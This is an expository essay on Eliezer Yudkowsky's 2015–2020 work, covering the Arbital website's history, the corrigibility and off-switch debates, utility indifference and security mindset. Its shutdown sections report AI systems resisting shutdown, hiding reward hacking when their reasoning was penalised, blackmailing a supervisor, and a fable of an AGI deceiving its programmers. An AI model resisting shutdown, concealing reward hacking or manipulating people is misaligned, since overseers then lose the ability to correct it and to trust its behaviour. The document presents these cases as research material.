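# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Essays and the Arbital Project, 2015–2020

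## MIRI under Nate Soares, and the Arbital website

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI would be dangerous unless somebody worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. In June 2015 Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had joined as a researcher the year before, succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. Yudkowsky was a research fellow, as he had been when MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

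MIRI's research at the time was mostly mathematical. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divided it into designing reliable agents, designing agents that tolerate their makers' errors, and specifying values.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it becomes more capable than they are. In its arguments, MIRI usually describes such a system by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For each action, the system multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

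The main works of the period are:

- 2015–2017: Arbital, a website for explanations
- May 2016: a talk at Stanford on why alignment is hard
- October 2017: the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence"
- November 2017: the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, and two dialogues on "security mindset"
- November 2018: MIRI's announcement that it would keep most of its research private

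### How Arbital was meant to work

Yudkowsky conceived Arbital as a successor to Wikipedia, and most wanted it to explain AI safety. The fullest history is *Arbital postmortem* (2018) by Alexei Andreev, the programmer who founded the company. Andreev warns that his dates are fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and the two other team members reviewed the text before he posted it.

An Arbital page was meant to explain a single concept, whereas a Wikipedia article collects facts about a subject. Each page's "requisites" recorded the other pages a reader needed first and the ones this page taught. The site could use these to build a reading path. If page C requires B and B requires A, a reader who already knows A gets B and then C, while a beginner gets all three. A page could also have several versions for different audiences, and hovering over a link showed a short summary of the linked page.

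Explanations were only the start. By the summer of 2015 the plan had five parts, which the team meant to tackle roughly in order:

1. Explanations.
2. Debate, with comments of high quality kept in one place.
3. Notifications, so that readers and writers would hear of replies and proposed edits.
4. Rating, a way to tell good pages from bad ones that people could not easily game. Andreev thought that a good enough solution might replace Yelp.
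5. Karma, a score for each user that would settle what the user could do, and whether standing in mathematics should count for anything in art.

Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on the design. Andreev guesses that the team built perhaps 15% of what was in it.

### From the pitch to the closure

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked up earlier attempts to map knowledge online, found that nearly all of them had failed, and said no. In January 2015, tired of looking for a better startup idea, he changed his mind, reasoning that at worst he would make a tool that only Yudkowsky found useful. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. When Andreev showed people the work in April, they responded with little enthusiasm. A private beta for MIRI followed at the end of the year, but it took many months for anyone at MIRI besides Yudkowsky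 to start using it, and then only slowly.

Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team made mathematics its main subject because a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, seemed unlikely to win general respect. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the law for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and Soares wrote one on logarithms. Readers loved the Bayes guide, which was the showpiece, but the team could not tell whether this was because of the format or Yudkowsky's prose.

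At its peak, the site had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers were redirected from an older Bayes guide by Yudkowsky, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people Arbital attracted on its own. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors. According to Andreev, most of them invested because of Yudkowsky.

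Around the same time, the three staff decided things were going badly. They were waiting on Yudkowsky for design decisions, and he often overruled them when they made their own. So they took over the product and switched its focus from explanations to debate. They built the new version around claims, pages that each held one proposition. Readers voted on a claim by giving a probability or a degree of agreement, and everyone could see where opinion was divided. Bloggers could reuse claims in later posts. LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that had grown out of Yudkowsky's earlier writing, was in decline. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Andreev (posting as alexei) and Eric B (2016) offered Arbital as the place where LessWrong's scattered community could talk.

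Andreev burned out in early 2017, took a month off, and came back convinced that almost nobody would put work into better online debate, even if they said they wanted it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on "Arbital 2.0", a social network with separate channels for each topic, aimed first at mathematicians because hardly any blogging software handled formulas well. He emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies, but then he burned out again. By January 2018 he was shutting the company down and handing the software to MIRI.

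### Users first, or the product first

Andreev and Yudkowsky had disagreed since 2015 about when to look for users. Andreev wanted to build something small and get feedback on it. Yudkowsky thought users could not give useful feedback on a product they had not seen working. He believed he could judge the design himself and bring in users once the product was ready.

Yudkowsky (2017) published a version of the argument in *Blind Empiricism*, a November 2017 essay that became part of *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the essay, an unnamed "Startup Founder 1" wants to put a primitive version in front of people as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky predicts that they will not want it. He argues that a "minimum viable product" has to be the best tool anywhere for at least one task, however small. In his view, people will not switch to anything less, and the founder learns nothing from their refusal that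 he could not have predicted by thinking a little about users. Andreev says in the postmortem that he is Founder 1.

This reasoning is fair, since a test that you already expect to fail tells you little by failing. But Arbital also relied on the assumption that people would write good explanations for free, which could be checked without any software. A commenter with startup experience suggested some simple tests under the postmortem: ask people to write something before building the site, or spend a week putting one guide up as a plain web page and see how many readers sign up for more. Andreev himself regrets that he did not draw detailed mock-ups of the screens and show them to people. He also thinks he should have seen that Yudkowsky was not typical of other users, since hardly anyone except textbook authors writes explanations on that scale.

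Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his design had included incentives for writers, which the team never built, and that he had always said he did not expect the existing versions to attract many users. Andreev grants that finishing the product might have been the better choice. Nobody has refuted Yudkowsky's account, but that is a weak defense when the team followed his plan for a year and a half and ended up with a product that had one heavy user.

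The shortage of writers is better documented. In an earlier status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, the team had already given it as the reason the mathematics failed, and Andreev repeats that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but almost nobody would spend the time to write them. Qiaochu Yuan, whom the team had asked for mathematics pages in 2016, explained why he never wrote any, though he happily answered questions on Math StackExchange. There, someone's question gave him a topic and an audience, and thanks arrived within the hour or so, whereas on Arbital nobody was asking. Arbital's modular design, which was supposed to make it good to read, also made writing harder for him. If he wrote a few pages of a sequence, their clarity would depend on other people's pages that he had not checked; if he wrote the whole sequence, he had to keep all of it in his head for a reader he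 could only imagine.

Wikipedia is hard to square with this diagnosis, because people wrote it even though it too has no one asking questions and gives its authors little public credit. One commenter, the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia, replied that most of it was written by dedicated volunteers rather than passing strangers. These volunteers belonged to an organisation with ranks, feedback, quarrels and real power to be gained, he or she said, and much of the early work on the Czech edition went into translating norms and setting up ways to settle disputes. Arbital had a little of this, since Eric Bruylant worked part-time on guidelines and on a chat channel that the dozen regulars enjoyed. Andreev accepted most of the criticism but added that a Wikipedia page is much easier to start than a page that has to teach.

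### The problem of fully updated deference

While Arbital's mathematics section stalled, its section on AI alignment, which Yudkowsky had wanted from the start, kept growing. He, Soares, the researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote pages for it, many of which named a single way for an AI's goal to go wrong, such as "edge instantiation". The page on the "problem of fully updated deference" is among the most argued over because it criticised a rival research programme.

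Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements for a corrigible AI: it shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, it neither prevents nor causes the button press, it passes these traits on to any new agents it makes, and it otherwise pursues its goal. An agent with a fixed utility function tends to fail these requirements because being shut down usually gives it low utility.

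Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed a solution it calls an assistance game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists its principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out what this implies for the off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait, which lets the human switch it off.

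Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 60%, and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. In general, if U is the action's worth to the human, the gain is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), where E is the expected value.

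Waiting for the human helps the robot only when the human's decision gives it new information, so the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the human makes the wrong call one time in twenty, the value of waiting drops to about 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

Yudkowsky objects that the robot can get the information without accepting the shutdown. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) retold the argument with paperclips, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a flawed attempt to teach an AI human values leaves it wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it thinks is equally likely to be red or blue. It scores a universe of paperclips at 100 if the colour is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it lets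 itself be shut down, humans will build a world with few paperclips but plenty of their favourite colour, which the AI scores at 70. Taking time to learn the colour first reduces the AI's score by 5.

| The AI's option | If red is right | If blue is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red clips now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept shutdown | 70 | 70 | 70 |
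| Refuse shutdown, learn the colour, then make clips | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the last row is left out, the AI accepts shutdown and the scheme seems to work. When the row is included, the AI resists shutdown unless learning the colour would lower its score by more than 30 points. The AI can predict this, so it has reason to protect itself before it has learned anything. Once it knows the colour, it has "fully updated" and learns nothing more from a human trying to switch it off. The humans are doing so because they want neither kind of paperclip, but none of the AI's hypotheses allow for that.

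The obvious repairs have problems. The designers might make human behaviour uninformative, so that the AI gains nothing by watching people. But the AI scored shutdown at 70 only because it believed that humans act on the right colour, and such behaviour reveals the colour. If the designers instead give the AI a doubt that no evidence can settle, it will learn all it can, then average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average like any fixed goal. They also cannot count on rewriting the AI's learning rule, because an AI that expects the old rule to lead to paperclips will expect a new rule to produce fewer of them. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could believe its own final conclusion would be wrong even after allowing for that belief, but he had no formal proposal for one.

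In an exchange that Alexander published, Russell replied that the AI ends up certain of something terrible only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI that starts with a broad range of possibilities narrows them gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously along the way. If its list lacks the exact truth but includes something 99.9% as good, people still do far better than they could unaided. Russell added that "keep observing" is itself an action, which the AI would propose and let the human veto unless the action was sure to be harmless.

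Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops asking once it judges further evidence not worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain, and that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would converge on values far from human ones. If the rule were perfect, nobody would need to switch the AI off. But the AI still would not let itself be switched off, so a single mistake in the rule would be permanent. Alexander declined to pick a side and said the disagreement was about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

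The MIRI side has the stronger case on the narrower point that uncertainty about goals does not by itself make an AI correctable, and some of the support comes from Russell's own group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that with other sources it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved that an AI which observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. This does no harm in their model, which assumes that the AI and the human share the same payoffs. Harm arises when the AI has the payoffs wrong, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown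 command. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on much less, such as one small module that engineers had verified.

More recent work has fixed a milder problem. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two block shapes, and only the human knows which. At the decisive moment, placing a block to the side is the only sensible move for the shape the human wants, but one of two sensible moves for the other shape. Seeing that move therefore only doubles the robot's odds on the right shape. If the robot started with 30% belief in that shape, its belief rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 46%, and it finishes the wrong one. When the starting belief is below one third, no move by the human can prevent this. If the robot instead assumes that the human chooses moves partly to communicate, the same move identifies the right shape in one step. This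 works because the right shape is among those the robot considers, whereas Yudkowsky worried about a robot whose list of possible goals omits the right one.

### What became of the pages

Arbital.com stayed online for years after the company closed, but it deteriorated until nobody could register or log in and pages loaded slowly or not at all. On 20 February 2025, the LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had worked with MIRI to move all the public content to its own wiki. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of it, mostly on alignment. The team planned to redirect the old links once he approved.

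The pages had never had a set reading order, so the LessWrong staff picked about twenty and arranged them in a sequence, with help from paid test readers. Alternative versions of a page, hover summaries and claims with probability votes all work on the new site. Requisites and reading paths are read-only and appear only on the old pages, and nobody can add them to new ones.

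## Why Yudkowsky expected alignment to be hard: the Stanford talk and the security dialogues

The off switch that Yudkowsky and Russell argued over was already central to *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016 (Yudkowsky, 2016). In the abstract, he set aside Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human and asked whether someone who could write down the preferences of an arbitrarily smart agent could get it to safely do something as simple as moving one strawberry onto a plate.

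### Why the talk gives agents utility functions

Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxi rides in a circle. Yudkowsky's subtler example is that most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second choice is the first one played only if a coin lands heads. A bookmaker can therefore charge such a person a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble before the toss, and another penny to switch back if it lands heads. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the talk, Yudkowsky concludes that an agent advanced enough to have stopped making such mistakes will behave as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities.

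Yudkowsky's argument proves less than he needed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories of the world. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to histories containing those twitches and 0 to the rest. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without pursuing a goal in the world. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the usual theorems do not even show that an agent without a utility function must suffer sure losses. An agent can lack a preference between two options and still avoid such losses by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

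Most of the talk's argument still holds under the weaker premise that engineers build a system that searches hard for actions leading to a specified result.

### The cauldron

Yudkowsky's example of such a system is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He took the scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the room floods.

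The function has two faults. First, it leaves out other things a human cares about. The slides for *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016) list a human's scores as −10 for a flooded workshop, −1000 for a death, +0.2 if the result is funny, and a great deal more. The omissions do no harm while the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but they matter once it can think of pouring again and again. Second, the function sets no point at which the robot should stop. A 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance, so one more bucket is always worth pouring.

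An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for every other change the robot makes, so that a full cauldron scores 1 minus the "impact". Yudkowsky first tried defining impact as the number of things in the robot's model of the world that its action affects. This works until the robot learns about gravity and finds that every particle it moves pulls on every other. A moving hand accelerates the Moon by roughly 10^−30 metres per second squared. Since every action then affects everything, all actions carry the same penalty, and the penalty no longer affects which action the robot chooses.

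His second try measures how far an action moves the world from where it would be if the robot did nothing. Under this rule, a robot that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway, because that keeps the death statistics unchanged. It can also rearrange the atmosphere freely, since weather is chaotic and any action would have displaced the air molecules anyway. And it gains by making the world look as though it had done nothing, which may mean deceiving people.

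### The suspend button

Switching the robot off is harder than it looks. It would fill fewer cauldrons if it were suspended, so it builds other robots to carry on if anything happens to it, even though survival is not one of its goals in itself. Yudkowsky argued that very different goals lead to this behaviour, just as trips to Toronto and Tokyo both begin with a ride to the airport. This tendency is usually called instrumental convergence.

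So the designers need a robot that accepts the switch. Suppose that while the button is off, the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, and that once the button is on, it scores 1 for suspending itself safely and 0 otherwise. Let filling succeed with probability 0.99 and suspending with probability 0.999. If p is the probability that someone presses the button, the robot expects

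0.99 × (1 − p) + 0.999 × p = 0.99 + 0.009p

This total rises with p, so the robot does better if it presses the button or alarms the programmers until they press it. If suspending worked only 90% of the time, the total would be 0.99 − 0.09p, and the robot would try to stop the programmers from pressing the button.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether humans use their safeguard, which in his scenario is a person with a finger on a detonator. In the talk's version, the designers add a correction, θ, to the robot's utility whenever the button is on. θ is the best normal utility the robot can expect minus the best suspend utility, here 0.99 − 0.999 = −0.009. The robot now expects 0.99 whether the button is on or off, so its expected utility no longer depends on p.

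But a θ fixed in advance goes out of date. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent that wins the lottery. Its prospects in normal operation improve, and it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. To keep up, the designers must have the agent recalculate the correction for every action it considers, and this is where the scheme breaks. For a given action, let N be the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and S the suspend utility it expects if somebody does. Then θ = N − S, and the total is

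(1 − p) × N + p × (S + θ) = (1 − p) × N + p × N = N

S and p have both disappeared. The agent ranks its actions by normal utility alone, as if nobody would ever press the button. Suppose it could save a little effort by disconnecting the button:

| First action | N | S | θ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the working button | 0.990 | 0.999 | −0.009 | 0.990 |
| Disconnect it | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

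Disconnecting scores 0.001 higher, even though the agent can then no longer suspend, because θ offsets the whole loss. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the gain and however large the loss from being unable to suspend. An agent whose button still works does suspend when someone presses it, but it will not give up any utility to keep the button working or to build one into the machines it makes.

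The same formula rewards managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. This raises N to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

In Yudkowsky's third attempt, the agent assumes a fixed probability that the button will be pressed and picks the best policy on that assumption. The policy must then produce the same probability. The agent maximises E[normal | OFF] × P(OFF) + E[suspend | ON] × P(ON). (The slides and transcript pair ON and OFF the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Often no policy meets the condition. In an example from Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press. It plans to press the button only if the asteroid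 hits, because it reasons that this lowers the chance of a hit to 10%. But that plan makes a press 99% likely. If the agent assumes 99% instead, it plans to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. Assuming 1%, it returns to the first plan.

### Where the shutdown problem stands

Results since 2016 have been mostly negative for agents that maximise a single quantity. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, summed over time, can meet all five requirements from 2015 across a class of environments. In these environments the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or overwrite its own reward.

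Some researchers have therefore turned to agents with gaps in their preferences, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends in its title. Thornley applied his point about coherence by proposing agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, and so never favour a longer life over a shorter one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to fit this proposal. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

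Thorstad objects to how much such an agent loses. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, the agent averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The design requires some loss of this kind, because an agent that always chose the longer game would be acting to stay switched on.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem threatens catastrophe. The proofs that agents resist shutdown, including one by Thornley, don't account for the effect of a human asking the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares what people want may obey simply because they want it to stop. The first reason faces the problem of fully updated deference, since an agent that thinks it has nothing left to learn gets no evidence from the request. The second is stronger, and it only requires an agent to give human wishes some weight, which is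 much less demanding than having exactly the right values.

Tests on real models have had mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad examines, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. These models kept working on their task much as the cauldron robot would, but unlike the robot, most of them allowed the shutdown when given clear instructions.

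### Problems that computing power would not solve

In the talk, Yudkowsky also discussed how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people murdered. MIRI wanted to show formally how an agent could reason this way about its successors. A program can check that its successor plays perfect tic-tac-toe by running through every game, but it cannot check a smarter successor that way. MIRI first tried formal logic, but an obstacle related to Gödel's theorems meant that the agent could not trust a successor that used mathematics as powerful as its own.

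Yudkowsky's test for such problems was whether anybody could solve them with unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, and the remaining work, which took 47 years, was making a computer fast enough to beat the world champion. Yudkowsky said that if nobody could write the program even with unlimited power, people were confused about the problem itself. MIRI later called clearing up this kind of confusion "deconfusion".

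### The smile-maximizer

Yudkowsky used a fable to explain how developers who mean well, as most do, could still fail. He did not present it as the most likely future. Programmers build an AGI to produce smiles, and at first it can only do this by making people happy. After an upgrade it thinks of giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. Then it gets smarter and plans to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. By now it understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew its plan, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

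He used the story to explain four kinds of failure:

- Edge instantiation: optimising hard for a goal leads to an extreme way of meeting it. The AGI's goal counts smiles and ignores everything else about them, so it might fill the galaxies with molecule-sized smiling faces.
- Unforeseen instantiation: the designers miss the true maximum because they cannot search all the possibilities, and their minds discard the absurd ones. The programmers imagined happy people and never thought of heroin.
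- Context disaster: the best option is good among the few that the AI has during development, and bad among the many it has later. Making people happy was the best way to get smiles only until the AGI could think of others.
- Nearest unblocked strategy: after a penalty blocks the best option, the new best option may be a close relative that barely escapes the penalty, as the brain's own opiates escape a ban on drugs.

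Experts make the second mistake too. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that an AI should seek to compress its data, since science and art do so. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would do best by building a device that encrypts strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, because the key would let the AI compress data that had looked random into something very short.

Nearest unblocked strategies are the easiest of these failures to look for in present systems, and Google reported a likely case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from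 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track actual hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

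This fits Yudkowsky's description well. The penalty blocked hacking that the model talked about, and silent hacking replaced some of it. In the fable, the AGI finds the loophole because it has become smarter and is looking for one. In Google's run, however, training may have favoured whatever escaped the penalty, without the model planning anything. If so, the failure is easier to produce than the fable suggests, but the case is weak evidence that patching leads to catastrophe. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

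Yudkowsky acknowledged that the disasters he described depend on how capable AI becomes. An AI below human level may never realise that its programmers could change its goal, people can switch off an AI that never surpasses them, and slow progress would give them warnings. He thought that people disputed rapid progress the most, but that most of the disasters did not require it. In 2016 he said that existing systems were far from having that kind of insight into their programmers, but this was no longer true by 2025. In a test that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

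### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

At the end of the talk, Yudkowsky compared alignment to building rockets, space probes and secure codes. In November 2017, he developed the security comparison in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave, and a billion random inputs arrive every second. Only one input in 10^2300 is bad, so the program would typically run for about 10^2291 seconds before receiving one. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so random testing will never reveal the fault, but an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input. Coral's point is that the danger comes from any process that selects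 for unusual states, not only from clever enemies, as Amber first assumes.

Coral then distinguishes two skills, ordinary paranoia and security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere, perhaps adding more keys in more places. An attacker who can read the whole disk gets round all these defences. Security mindset means finding the assumptions that the system's safety depends on and removing them. For passwords, this means storing only a "hash" of each one, the output of a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type, so safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Coral would hide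 the file as well, but only as a second line of defence.

Yudkowsky applies this to AGI in his own voice. He argues that designers should have an AI suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, so that they don't have to guess how fast it might improve overnight. The AI should also use only methods that its operators have allowed in advance. But the suspension relies on the AI willingly stopping and waiting, which he had told his Stanford audience nobody knew how to specify.

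Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. Security is hard because attackers look for flaws, and in ordinary training nobody does. Neural networks also keep working after changes that would break most software, such as swapping some of their layers or averaging the weights of two related models. One reply follows from Coral's correction of Amber. Training is itself a search for whatever scores well, and in Google's run it led to silent hacking with no attacker present. A network's tolerance of such changes is little assurance against a search, for the same reason that testing random inputs never turns up the bad ones. But Pope's objection is still a reason not to assume that the search will be as hostile as a human attacker. That depends on what goals training produces, which can't be determined by analogy.

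### Late additions and the logistic success curve

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million for drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. Amber supposes someone can add security then, like a password screen.

Coral answers that every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part those parts interact with. Builders must therefore choose a smaller and simpler design from the start. OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, does less than a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does, because its developers could not check more code to their standard. Ordinary testing does not force builders to work this way, because it removes the bugs that users often meet and leaves the ones found only by someone looking for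 them. Coral estimates that a secure version of a novel system takes at least 50% or two years longer to build, whichever is less. A better method will not close the gap, because a careless rival can use it too and skip the checks.

Amber hopes that good advice could still raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that help multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000:1 against and advice makes them five times better, they become 200,000:1 against, and the chance rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement takes a project with a 15% chance from odds of 15:85 to 75:85, or about 47%. The chance of success follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve as effort increases, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Coral links the flat bottom to the "law of continued failure", Yudkowsky's idea that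 people who fail badly enough at something usually go on failing.

Commenters objected that Coral's odds are overconfident, and simple arithmetic supports their objection. Coral has never met Topaz and admits that Amber may have misdescribed him. If there is a 5% chance that Amber did, and the project would then have a 15% chance of success, its overall chance is at least 0.75%, thousands of times better than one in a million. In Coral's defence, the argument depends less on the exact number than on how little better odds help when the odds are very long. At 1,000:1 against, advice that improves the odds fivefold only raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. But Coral uses the extreme number to call the project hopeless. With the 5% doubt included, the same advice would raise the overall chance from 0.75% to about 2.3%, which could be well worth the effort if the stakes were as high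 as Yudkowsky believes they are with AI.

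## Why experts and institutions may fail to act in time: the fire alarm essay and Inadequate Equilibria

In the autumn of 2017 Yudkowsky also wrote about the experts and institutions that people might expect to step in if AI projects were heading for disaster. "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (13 October) opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. If each student in a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

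Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, and this "common knowledge" lets people leave without embarrassment. He predicted that there would be plenty of signs of approaching AGI but never the equivalent of a fire alarm, because people would dispute every sign until somebody had built AGI.

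### Five reasons not to wait

The essay answers people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work. Yudkowsky first replies with an example from Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw alien ships that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about the landing at once, and anyone who wanted to wait would have to say what should be done and when. Those who wanted to put off work on AGI had no such schedule.

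Yudkowsky then cites two historical examples. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people have also said "fifty years" and been right, but he argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is a few years away or fifty.

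Both examples are inventions that worked, so we can't tell from them how often such forecasts are wrong. Fermi's forecast was also less mistaken than it sounds. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. A 10% chance was enough to act on, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted people to conclude about AGI.

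His third reason is that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else predicts it from what they know themselves. When Fermi's reactor was running in a Chicago squash court, physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades off. His fourth reason is that better tools make hard work easier, though researchers often cited the difficulty of their own work as a sign that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so researchers can't use that feeling to tell whether AGI is near.

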